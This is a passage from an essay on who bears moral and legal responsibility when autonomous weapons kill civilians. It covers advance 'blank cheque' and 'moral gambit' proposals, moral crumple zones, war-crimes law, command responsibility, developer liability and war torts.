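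Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some blameless accidents are acceptable, but they think it close to begging the question to assume that regulators can set standards for AI as they do for bridges. Engineers know much more about how floods damage bridges than about what an adaptive system will do in a village unlike those in its tests, especially when several companies have shaped its behaviour. Until someone can measure the risk, an army cannot show that it has met Simpson and Müller's conditions.

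Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery, and to stop seeing them as disrespectful. They may be right, but people can get used to things that are wrong. Their stronger point is that a villager has good reason to prefer the weapon less likely to kill her, even if nobody would be to blame for her death.

Königs also doubts that gaps matter much. He rejects the worries that they encourage harmful behaviour and that they violate the rules of just war. His point about negligence partly answers the first worry. If a gap opens only when nobody was careless, a commander who wants to avoid blame has to take care first. But if investigators cannot work out why the drone attacked, they may be unable to tell whether the commander was careful.

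Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps, although he had earlier warned of the retribution gap. His argument covers only reliable machines and tragic choices, such as which of two patients should get the only ventilator, where nobody can fully reconcile the competing obligations. People who make these choices may suffer for it, and others often blame them unfairly. Delegating the choice to another person shifts the suffering to that person. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but we gain the full benefit only if we do not then look for a human to blame.

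In war, this could apply when the camp is real but a family lives next to it, because the commander must weigh the family's lives against the military advantage. It does not apply when someone mistakes a shovel for a rifle, which is an error rather than a conflict of obligations. Even the family's case differs from the hospital's, because patients have an interest in a hospital that allocates ventilators well, while the family may gain nothing from the strike. The commander's distress may also do some good if it makes him hesitate.

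### Four gaps

In most of this debate, "the gap" means that nobody deserves the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this the culpability gap and distinguish it from three others, some of which the replies address much more fully than others.

| Gap | What would be missing in the village case | Which replies close it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the deaths | Königs and Schulzke, if somebody was careless; Taylor, if blaming a group is enough. Simpson and Müller and Danaher leave it open and defend some cases of it |
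| Moral accountability | People who can explain to one another, and to the families, what happened and why | Himmelreich, in part: the commander can explain why he launched the drone, but perhaps not why it attacked |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the strike to the public | Smith and Taylor, if the institutions and their contractors have to open their records |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent such deaths and are able and willing to carry it out | Smith and Simpson and Müller, if governments enforce the duties they describe |

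The culpability gap is the only one that an army cannot close with more effort, because an inquiry cannot find a culprit if nobody did anything wrong. But it is not unjust to make a careful commander explain the strike to an inquiry, and a ministry can refuse to buy software whose maker will not let investigators examine it. So an army could honestly promise that officers will always have to explain such deaths, but not that someone will always deserve punishment for them.

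The active responsibility gap begins long before anyone launches a drone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Smith, who has taught military ethics to officers and midshipmen, found another example in the computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics. These simulations include no civilians, yet they indirectly influence which weapons the military buys and how it plans to use them.

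## Can an officer agree in advance to answer for the machine?

Some philosophers have suggested that an officer could close the responsibility gap by agreeing, before the launch, to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does. This is the closest proposal in philosophy to the accountability statement in the 2022 experiment. Such an agreement can commit an officer to explaining the deaths, and perhaps to giving up his command because of them, but it cannot make a careful officer guilty and means little unless the army enforces it.

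### A blank cheque

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept most of Sparrow's argument. But they think he overlooked the option of a general or a president accepting "blank check" responsibility for the machines in advance, even for acts that nobody intended or predicted.

They admit that this resembles scapegoating, because it blames someone who may not have caused the act. Unlike a scapegoat, though, the person who signs knows the terms and can refuse. They compare her to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' misconduct because she accepted that burden with the job. In return, the signer has the prestige of the office and would get credit for anything the machines did well.

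Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse autonomous weapons, and they are writing about the very capable machines Sparrow describes. They think humans are already responsible for today's military robots, because humans program and activate them. But an officer could just as well agree in advance to answer for a Harpy.

Their account of consent is less convincing. They want the signature to be voluntary, but also a non-negotiable condition of holding the office. A general who must sign or give up a promotion is under some pressure, and such pressure is normal in an army. They reply that anyone who forces her to sign becomes responsible instead. That rule is sensible but would be hard to apply. They also compare her consent to that of patients who join medical research, but those patients accept a risk to themselves, while the general's signature concerns a risk to villagers, who have not consented.

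### The moral gambit

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a stricter version, which *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) describes and criticises. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon make a "moral gambit". They go ahead knowing that it may do things nobody can predict, hope that it won't, and accept moral responsibility if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that each person must choose this responsibility freely, rather than acquire it with a job, and must accept any blame as a judgement on their own character. They add that only people with a real choice about the weapon can make the gambit.

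The institution has duties in return to officers who agree to answer for the machine. It should buy systems whose workings people can understand, find out how predictable they are, and make sure the people deciding know the technology and the place where they will use it. It should weigh the risks and benefits of each use, try to prevent deaths, and keep information about the weapon's development available. It also needs a process for finding mistakes and making amends, and regular ethical audits of the weapons and of how it buys and uses them.

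Even with all these safeguards, Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. With a lethal one, they argue, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. They would therefore reject using an autonomous drone against the camp in the survey story, no matter who accepted responsibility for it. However, they classify a weapon by its purpose, not its effect. A Harpy sent to destroy a radar might count as non-lethal if the army had reduced the risk to the radar's crew as far as possible.

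The ban on lethal gambits may be too broad, since an officer who orders artillery fire also gambles with lives. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that gunners know roughly how far their shells may stray, while nobody can list everything an adaptive machine might do. That is a good reason to treat unknown faults differently from known error rates, but many autonomous weapons have both.

### A colonel signs for a drone

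Suppose a colonel plans forty strikes on suspected insurgents with an autonomous drone. In tests, 5% of the drone's attacks hit civilians whom it had misidentified. At that rate, forty strikes would include two mistaken attacks on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Human pilots misidentify their targets 10% of the time, so they would make four on average. The colonel reads the test report and signs a statement accepting responsibility for whatever the drone does.

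On the ninth strike, the drone mistakes farmers for insurgents. On the twentieth, it loses its satellite signal, leaves the approved area and kills nine people in another district. Different companies wrote its navigation and mapping software, and the two programs conflict only after a rare sequence of signal failures. Neither the companies nor the army had thought to test for that sequence.

The signature changes little about the colonel's responsibility for the farmers' deaths. He knew about the 5% error rate and launched anyway, so he already had to answer for taking that risk, as Himmelreich's argument about control implies. He may not deserve blame for taking it, given that pilots would have made twice as many mistakes. But the signature is useful evidence, because he can't claim later that nobody told him the error rate.

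Signing makes more difference to the nine deaths in the other district. The colonel could otherwise have said that the software fault was the companies' business, but because he signed, he owes the families an account of why he sent the drone, what he checked and what went wrong. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm, just by declaring that they take responsibility. Giving permission works similarly, since saying the words changes what people owe each other. But Kiener thinks that such a declaration cannot make anyone liable to blame or punishment, and allows that even its effect on answerability may be limited. Kiener (2025) develops the related idea of "strict moral answerability", in which someone can owe an answer for a harm without having been at fault.

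Kiener seems right about blame. If I guarantee a friend's loan and the friend defaults, I owe the bank the money, but I haven't been reckless myself. The colonel's signature doesn't change what he knew or how carefully he acted. If signing could make him guilty, a general could become guilty of murder by signing for a lieutenant he had every reason to trust. Champagne and Tonkens reply that blame need not always depend on having caused the harm, and that automated warfare may be a good place to drop that requirement. An army could write its rules that way, but it still couldn't truthfully tell the families that the colonel had done anything wrong.

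Punishment is harder to judge because it takes many forms. An officer can fairly agree to lose his command if the drone fails, much as a football manager accepts that he may lose his job after a bad season. Consent does much less to justify prison, which condemns a person for what he did. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US military study centre, Filler describes a naval captain who loses her command over a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. Filler explains that the navy removes captains when they fail to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision, so the captain loses her command for a fault of her own. The colonel's case is different because he neither wrote the drone's software nor trained the people who did.

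### Who else the signature protects

Naming one person in advance can help others escape blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

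During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. After a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

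Champagne and Tonkens could point out that these operators never agreed to take the blame, whereas the colonel did. His consent makes the arrangement fairer to him, but it doesn't remove the danger to everyone else. The army could name him on the first day, and reporters would then have less reason to ask about the two software companies. Champagne and Tonkens mention that the US military certifies its equipment as fit for service, so that the operator has sole responsibility and the manufacturer has none. They say this simplifies matters, but it also creates the conditions for a moral crumple zone.

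One of Elish's cases suggests a remedy. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. An army could similarly finish its technical investigation before deciding what happens to the colonel, and state from the start that his signature does not release anyone else from responsibility.

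A state could also ask someone more senior to accept responsibility in advance. A minister can refuse to buy the drone or demand more tests, while a colonel usually can't. But Taddeo and Blanchard warn that details about a weapon's risks may get lost on the way up the chain of command. The minister may therefore understand the risks less well than the colonel would.

### Danaher's three doubts

Danaher considered a civilian version of the proposal, in which the senior managers of a robotics company would answer for its robots as commanders answer for their troops. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, restates Danaher's doubts about it in a reply to the philosopher Sven Nyholm. The examples are automated cars, but the doubts apply to drones too.

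Danaher worries most that a strict rule may punish people who do not seem to deserve it, and De Jong turns this into a dilemma. If the army punishes the colonel for a fault that nobody could have foreseen, many people will think it unjust, as many did when a court convicted Lieutenant Calley, who had far less of an excuse. If the army makes exceptions for such faults, the deaths will seem to deserve more punishment than anyone receives. The colonel's consent might make the strict rule look fairer, but none of the experiments on blame has tested whether the public would agree.

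Danaher also feared that strict responsibility could slow or block the development of useful machines. De Jong sets this point aside, though it strongly affects whether officers would sign.

His remaining doubt is that, while a chain of command is easy to find in one large company, scattered groups with no common management may build a robot together. Nyholm thinks we can still identify the people most responsible for an automated car by asking who supervises it, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. De Jong objects that the answers may not all be the same person. The driver may choose the destination while a company's software chooses the route, and the driver and the company may not really be working together. With the drone, the colonel chose the area, an operator watched the screen, and no single company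 understood how the two programs would interact.

A signature deals with this doubt better than with the others, because an army can name one person no matter how many people built the weapon. The alternative is to divide the blame, and de Jong doubts that many small shares would add up to the right total. But blame may not be a fixed amount that people split, since two people who plan a murder together are each fully guilty.

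### Is the gap a choice?

Filler argues that any accountability gap results from a "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the machine itself. In Filler's view, whoever authorised the use of force remains responsible, and the danger is that leaders will use the machine as a "moral car wash" and come to see a killing as something that software approved. Filler wants armies to deploy a system only when they can show who will answer for it, to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and to note by name who accepted each risk. Records alone are not enough, because a log can show how a drone reached its decision without anyone having to answer for it.

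Filler's view is largely right about the duty to explain. If the army cannot find out why the drone left its area, that is probably because it bought software it could not inspect, and it could have chosen otherwise. The view works less well for blame. The army also chose to accept a small risk of unknown faults, but if that choice was reasonable, it was neither negligent nor wrong. Filler would probably answer that an army must not use a weapon whose behaviour it cannot reliably predict in the conditions at hand. But testing cannot rule out every surprise, so this rule has to allow some risk, and some deaths will result from that risk.

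If armies can choose whether a responsibility gap exists, their incentives matter. Chomanski imagines Jay, a senior officer who makes the moral gambit and loses. Jay should normally face some legal, professional or reputational consequences, but Chomanski doubts that he would, at least in the United States. Commanders there have had a large say in whether to prosecute their subordinates, and an inquiry might expose the commanders' own mistakes. Voters and politicians know little about military affairs, and many reporters depend on officials for access. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Jay might still feel guilty. But if officers expect this much leniency, they will risk little by signing and may use the weapons too freely.

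Chomanski also sees a problem if the safeguards work. Suppose Kay, another officer, could use an autonomous weapon that could save lives, but an ethical audit is not quite finished. The analysis of risks and benefits clearly favours going ahead. Kay waits anyway, because people will blame her if she goes ahead and something goes wrong, but nobody will blame her for waiting, even though the weapon might have saved lives.

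Critics make the same complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Chomanski quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed the first genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to approve it after four months, when the average review took over two and a half years. Miller's supervisor found the evidence compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski finds similar caution among United Nations peacekeepers, who rarely use force to protect civilians even where their mandate allows it. According to two international lawyers, peacekeepers fear penalties for acting more than for failing to act.

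The comparison with the FDA is imperfect because an officer who keeps the drone on the ground will often send pilots or soldiers instead, and she may face plenty of blame if they die. She is more likely to be too cautious about using the drone when it would benefit only foreign villagers, since she would probably face no consequences if they died in a piloted strike.

### Would anyone sign?

Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept this responsibility. If nobody would, they think that might be enough to stop development of the weapons. Part of the rule's purpose would then be to let officers refuse, which would keep out weapons that the people who know them best do not trust.

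Whether that is a good result depends on why officers refuse. Suppose the army will punish the colonel for any mistaken attack. Signing would then give him an 87% chance of punishment, so he would be foolish to do it. He sends pilots instead, and they make four mistaken attacks on average, compared with two by the machine. His refusal protects his career, but civilians suffer the two extra attacks. Filler argues that a commander who avoids a more precise AI system to feel morally safe is also responsible for harm.

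If the colonel refuses because nobody can tell him what the drone does when it loses its signal, the rule has worked as intended. Filler holds that commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to let it kill.

An army could encourage the second kind of refusal without the first by punishing officers for failing to ask such questions, not for every bad result. It could also require the same signature for piloted strikes, so that an officer could not avoid responsibility by choosing the less accurate weapon. But an army can punish carelessness without making officers accept responsibility in advance, because a careless officer deserves blame even if he signed nothing. An officer who signed would still have to explain failures that no one could have foreseen, and he could lose his command.

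A survey of officers would be hard to interpret, because an officer risks nothing by giving a hypothetical signature. Even real signatures might be weak evidence about the weapon. If Chomanski is right about military leniency, the officers most willing to sign may be those who expect the army to protect them.

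## Whom can the law punish when an autonomous weapon kills civilians?

Courts can convict people who use an autonomous weapon to kill civilians on purpose, and some can also convict people whose reckless use of one kills civilians. Under the law of war crimes, normally nobody can be convicted for an error that nobody foresaw, even if an officer signed for the weapon and promised to explain its mistakes. Normally nobody can be convicted when a human pilot makes an honest mistake either, and lawyers disagree about whether that makes the gap in criminal liability for autonomous weapons acceptable.

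To test each legal route on one strike, suppose that the village lies in an enemy state. A commander orders an attack on a supposed training camp, and an operator launches the drone. Before it fires, her screen shows the people it has selected, and she has fifteen seconds to call it off. She does nothing. The nine dead turn out to be farm workers whose tools the drone took for rifles. The developer had seen the same error in tests. (Fewer written rules apply when a state fights insurgents, as in the survey story, but attacking civilians is a crime in both kinds of war.)

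### The charge of attacking civilians

The obvious charge is the war crime of attacking civilians. To convict under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its object, and that the accused intended civilians to be the object. Under the Statute, people intend a result if they want it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

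It is even debatable whether the commander and the operator carried out the attack, because they sent the drone to an area and it selected the nine people later. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the international lawyer Marta Bo cites her colleague Paola Gaeta, who finds it unclear whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the user's act. A court could reply that launching a weapon, like launching a missile, is an attack whatever the weapon does next. But that helps the prosecutor only a little, because the charge requires an attack on civilians and the people who launched the drone were attacking a camp.

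Intent is harder to prove after a machine's error than after a pilot's. If a pilot circles the village, has a clear view of the workers and fires three times, judges can infer what he meant to do. Judges can learn from the drone's records which target profile the workers matched, but little about what the commander or the operator wanted.

Kevin Jon Heller, who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) on war crimes, thinks critics exaggerate this difficulty. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that an officer who deliberately used the drone for murder would almost certainly leave evidence in his orders or the drone's programming. He accepts that knowledge and recklessness are harder to prove when a weapon is unpredictable, but an officer who keeps using a drone after it has attacked civilians can hardly claim ignorance.

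Treaties differ on how much the accused must have foreseen. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to people who act "wilfully", which lawyers have read to include recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness (Bo, 2022, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

| What the commander thought | Enough under Protocol I? | Enough under the Rome Statute? |
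|---|---|---|
| He wanted the villagers dead | Yes | Yes |
| He was practically certain that the drone would kill villagers | Yes | Yes |
| He saw a serious risk and launched anyway | Yes, on the usual reading | No, though lawyers dispute the case in which he accepted the deaths |
| He overlooked a risk that he should have seen | No | No |
| He made a reasonable mistake | No | No |

The disputed case concerns *dolus eventualis*, a state of mind between recklessness and knowledge in which someone foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Even if the ICC accepted this standard, prosecutors would often fail to meet it. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises Bo's earlier research, attributes this to the way autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide. An operator who has watched the drone choose correctly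 fifty times may not foresee any risk when she sees a shovel on her screen.

A commander who orders ninety strikes with the colonel's drone, which has a published error rate of 5%, can be 99% sure that at least one will go wrong. In a sense, he knows he will kill civilians. But a court would try him for a particular attack, which he aimed at fighters and which had only a 5% chance of going wrong. If near-certainty over a whole campaign were enough to convict, almost any general who ordered months of artillery fire would be a war criminal.

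The United States has joined neither treaty, so an American officer would probably face a court martial under US military law. That law includes offences that require only carelessness, such as negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. A careless commander could therefore commit a crime under US law without committing a war crime. Discussions of the responsibility gap often omit these lesser offences, although they cover some of the most likely failures, such as launching a weapon without reading its test report.

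### Fifteen seconds to stop it

The operator's worst failure may have been doing nothing while the drone prepared to fire. Bo discusses a similar case, in which a weapon programmed to hit a tank instead targets a bus full of civilians and its operator does not intervene. Attackers must by law verify their targets and suspend an attack they expect to be unlawful. But neither Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes neglecting these precautions a crime in itself.

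The prosecutor would have to argue that failing to stop an attack amounts to committing one. Most national legal systems accept this kind of argument when the accused had a duty to act, as when a parent lets a child starve. Article 86 of Protocol I also obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

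Whether an operator can be punished for failing to stop an attack also depends on how the treaty defines the crime. Under Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury, and someone can cause a death by failing to act. The Rome Statute defines the crime as "directing" an attack, which is harder to do by failing to act. Under either treaty, the operator must also have been able to prevent the deaths. If she was watching six drones, or if the picture was too poor to tell a shovel from a rifle, fifteen seconds may not have given her a real chance to do so.

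Now suppose that some insurgents were working in the field beside the farmers and the drone fired at everyone. This might be an indiscriminate attack, one that strikes military targets and civilians without distinction. Bo thinks attacks with autonomous weapons are more likely to break the ban on indiscriminate attacks than the ban on targeting civilians directly. But neither treaty makes indiscriminate attacks a separate war crime. International judges have instead treated them as attacks on civilians, for instance when the ICC tried the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. This is awkward because not caring whom you hit is a different state of mind from aiming at civilians.

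### Is the drone a subordinate?

Command responsibility seems better suited because it punishes superiors for what they failed to do. Article 87 of Protocol I requires commanders to prevent people under their control from breaching the law and, where necessary, to suppress and report breaches. Article 86 does not excuse a superior who failed to take all feasible steps to prevent a subordinate's breach if he had information that should have led him to conclude that the subordinate was about to commit it.

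These articles set out what states must require of their commanders. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes individual superiors criminally liable. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) identifies three main elements of this liability: a relationship between superior and subordinate, actual or presumed knowledge of the crimes, and a failure to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

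The operator is clearly the commander's subordinate. If she recognised the farmers and let the drone kill them out of hatred, and the commander had ignored her earlier threats, he could be liable too. But if she trusted the drone in good faith, she committed no war crime, so there was no crime for him to prevent or punish. Command responsibility then does not apply, however badly he supervised her.

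A few lawyers have tried to solve this problem by treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that an autonomous weapon can count as one because a commander can direct it, limit it to an area or a period, and withdraw it, much as he can with soldiers. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that a commander can do the same with any weapon, including a howitzer, which nobody regards as a subordinate.

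Her more important objection concerns what the law means by control. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese commander, the ICC defined effective control as the practical ability to prevent or repress crimes or to refer them to the authorities. The judges looked for signs such as the power to promote and discipline people. A commander cannot discipline a drone or hand it over for trial, and if he can never carry out these duties towards it, he lacks the kind of control the doctrine requires.

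Buchan and Tsagourias also have to explain how a machine without intentions can commit a crime. They rely on the idea that a superior may be liable even when his subordinate has an excuse. If a soldier with a severe mental illness kills prisoners, a court may acquit him but still convict the officer who knew he was dangerous and left him on guard. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the subordinate need only commit the harmful act, not intend it. Spadaro answers that such excuses apply to people in exceptional circumstances, whereas no drone can ever form an intention. She seems right about current law, and nearly all scholars who have written on the subject agree with her that a weapon cannot be a subordinate.

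Other scholars have proposed changing command responsibility to cover harm done by machines. Spadaro lists the lawyer Neha Jain among them. Jain's 2016 book chapter started, much as Matthias had, from the unpredictable errors of machines that adapt to their surroundings. A legislature could, for example, make a commander liable whenever he should have known that his weapon would attack civilians. This would amount to a new offence of using a weapon negligently, which governments would have to agree to create.

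The present rules on knowledge produce a strange result. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for his subordinates' crimes if he "should have known" about them, which is a standard of negligence. So a commander who carelessly overlooks an operator's murderous plans can be guilty of a war crime, while a commander who carelessly overlooks a drone's known fault cannot. The nine farmers are dead in both cases, and the second commander may have had the clearer warning. (Civilian superiors have more protection, since they must have consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to the crimes.)

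The doctrine can apply even when the culprit is unknown. Heller cites the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, in which international judges held that prosecutors need only show that the culprit belonged to a group under the accused's control. If somebody in the drone unit deliberately entered a false target profile, the unit's commander could be liable even if investigators never learned who it was. Some commentators still think the machine makes the doctrine almost useless. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that no single person can definitively be held responsible when developers, operators and the weapon itself all contribute to a decision, but this is too sweeping given the Orić ruling.

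Spadaro also thinks the doctrine is useful before anything goes wrong, because it helps define a superior's duties, such as supervising the people who launch the drones and acting on signs that they are misusing them. James Kraska, another lawyer she cites, has proposed a broader "command accountability" that includes administrative measures as well as criminal ones. An army could take administrative measures against our commander without proving that anyone committed a crime.

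### The developer

The developer knew more about the fault than anyone else, since its engineers had seen the drone confuse tools with rifles. Heller uses a similar example, in which a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it was unaware that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it knew. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime, so there is no accountability gap.

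This conclusion is doubtful. Aiding a crime normally requires that somebody else commit it, and in the example the officer is innocent and the machine cannot be guilty. The Rome Statute also requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who knows about a fault but hopes it won't matter has no such purpose. A prosecutor could try to charge the programmer with committing the crime through the unwitting officer, but would then have to prove intent or knowledge that civilians would die. Heller's argument is much stronger for an engineer who deliberately programs the drone to attack a village.

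Timing is another obstacle, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict and the engineers may have finished their work in peacetime, years before the war began. A court could treat the later killing as the time of the crime and the programming as a contribution to it. But the longer the interval, the more people act between the programming and the deaths. The army may have ignored a warning, changed the software or used the drone in surroundings it was not designed for.

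Bo expects such cases to depend on what the developer and the user could foresee. She thinks a test of causation may be impossible to apply when investigators cannot work out why a machine-learning system acted as it did. Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to review new weapons for legality, and Bo also raises the possibility of charging the officials who carry out these reviews. An official who approved the drone despite the test results made a distinct, documented decision, so the case might be easier to investigate than one against a large team of programmers.

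The ICC cannot try the company because it has jurisdiction only over human beings. Some countries, including the United States, allow criminal charges against corporations, but Germany does not. The families could sue the company for damages. In the United States, however, a military contractor generally has a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The developer may therefore owe nothing if it told the army about the shovels.

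### Payment without a guilty person

A claim against the state that sent the drone avoids many of these problems because it can succeed without proof that a particular soldier committed a crime. The claim must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it breached the state's international obligations. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. The decisions to buy, approve and launch the drone are human acts, though the drone's selection of the farmers may not be.

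Proving a breach is harder. The state normally owes nothing for an honest mistake, but if the army never tested the drone near farms, or didn't tell the commander about the fault, it probably failed to take feasible precautions.

Even when the state owes reparation, the families usually can't claim it themselves. Their own government has to do so, and it may trade the claim away in a peace settlement. Foreign courts offer little help, because states generally have immunity there for what their armies do in war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for massacres in the Second World War. The American law that lets people sue the government excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country.

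The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed closing this gap with "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which a civil court orders compensation. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that states should be strictly liable when their autonomous weapons seriously violate the law of war, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Domestic law has a precedent for this, as a company that uses explosives often has to pay for the damage however careful it was.

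In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful harm. She argued that the law of war has a "built-in accountability gap" because it gives civilians no individual remedy for harm caused by lawful acts. Under the 2022 proposal, the state would have to compensate the nine farmers' families even after an honest mistake, as well as the relatives of a family killed beside a real camp in a lawful strike. Prosecutors could still charge anyone who committed a war crime, just as a drunk driver can face both a criminal trial and a claim for damages.

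Strict liability could make weapons safer as well as compensate victims. Suppose, for illustration, that a software correction costs $2 million and would prevent two mistaken strikes that would each kill nine people. A state that owes $150,000 for every death would avoid $2.7 million in compensation by making the correction, while a state that owes nothing would have no financial reason to make it. If the amount owed is too low, a rich state could still decide to pay compensation rather than prevent the deaths.

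The main obstacle to war torts is that states would have to accept the liability. A country defending itself against invasion would object to paying for lawful strikes on the invader, and someone would have to decide which side's weapon killed whom. Nor would they satisfy people who want to see an officer punished. But a fund that pays after every mistaken strike could be worth more to victims' families than the remote chance of a conviction.

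### Do human soldiers leave the same gap?

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), the best-known early statement of the legal case against fully autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch argued that the weapons would leave gaps in accountability under both direct and command responsibility. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Human Rights Watch saw no plausible way to close these gaps and therefore called for a complete ban.

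Heller objects that this argument leaves out human soldiers. Accountability gives a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if they leave more killings unpunished than human soldiers do. He lists cases in which people kill civilians without committing a war crime. A bombardier aims at a military base, and the wind unexpectedly carries some of the bombs into a neighbourhood. A soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he takes it for a tank. Another shoots a small child, believing that her stuffed animal is a grenade. An honest mistaken belief rules out a war crime, even if it was grossly negligent.

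Such mistakes are common. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He accepts that autonomous weapons will make errors for which no one is criminally responsible, but argues that the important question is whether they will make such errors more often than people do. He finds a gap in command responsibility unique to these weapons only when an unidentified person is guilty and that person's whole group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

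Heller's test leaves unclear what would make one accountability gap larger than another, which matters because a safer weapon could make accountability rarer. Suppose human pilots wrongly kill civilians in ten of every hundred strikes, and a court could convict someone for two of those ten. Autonomous drones do so in five of every hundred, and a court could convict nobody. The number of wrongful strikes that go unpunished falls from eight to five, but their share of all wrongful strikes rises from 80% to 100%. Heller would prefer the drones, because fewer civilians die. Someone who thinks a person should answer for each wrongful killing could still say that the gap has grown.

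Bo agrees that the gap exists, but not that anyone should accept it as inevitable. She thinks it makes little sense to compare human errors with machine errors, because armies mostly combine people with machines instead of replacing them. Programmers choose the data, software suggests targets, and officers approve them. She cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli program that recommended people as targets. A source in the report said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man. If he approved the wrong man, the error would come partly from the program and partly from the people who gave him so little time.

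She also doubts that anyone has the figures needed for Heller's comparison. Armies keep much of their data secret, good statistics on human targeting errors are scarce, and a drone's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. Calling something a "mistake" can also hide a failure of the system. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate, while the commander thinks he relied on good information.

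Bo wants to reconsider the basic elements of criminal responsibility rather than ask whose gap is larger. She expects courts to look more at failures to supervise, and at the risks that people could foresee and understand. When she wrote, no one had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, so courts would have little to guide them. She also fears that courts will put too much responsibility on the nearest operator, as has happened after accidents with automated aircraft.

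Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies to her on accuracy and teamwork. He says that the comparison is an empirical matter and that the result will differ between the air and a crowded city. He argues that a state wishing to use an autonomous weapon has to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. People can trust a machine too much, but they can also overrule it when it is right. He does not address her argument that the law should change.

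Heller has a good argument against banning autonomous weapons merely because they share a defect with human warfare, and Bo has a good argument for repairing that defect in both. The two arguments are compatible. If governments made it a war crime to kill civilians recklessly, the rule would apply to pilots, drone operators and the officers above them. It would not cover an error that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Bo raises most of her reforms as questions and does not say how far the law should go.

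### The rules in December 2026

Governments have repeatedly said that humans must remain responsible, but they have not settled how. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for accountability under international law, including by operating the weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". A further principle is that the weapons should not be described as if they were people, which counts against treating a drone as a subordinate.

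These principles are the closest international equivalent to the accountability statement in the 2022 experiment, but they are not binding. The phrase "in accordance with international law" also subjects them to all the limits of existing law.

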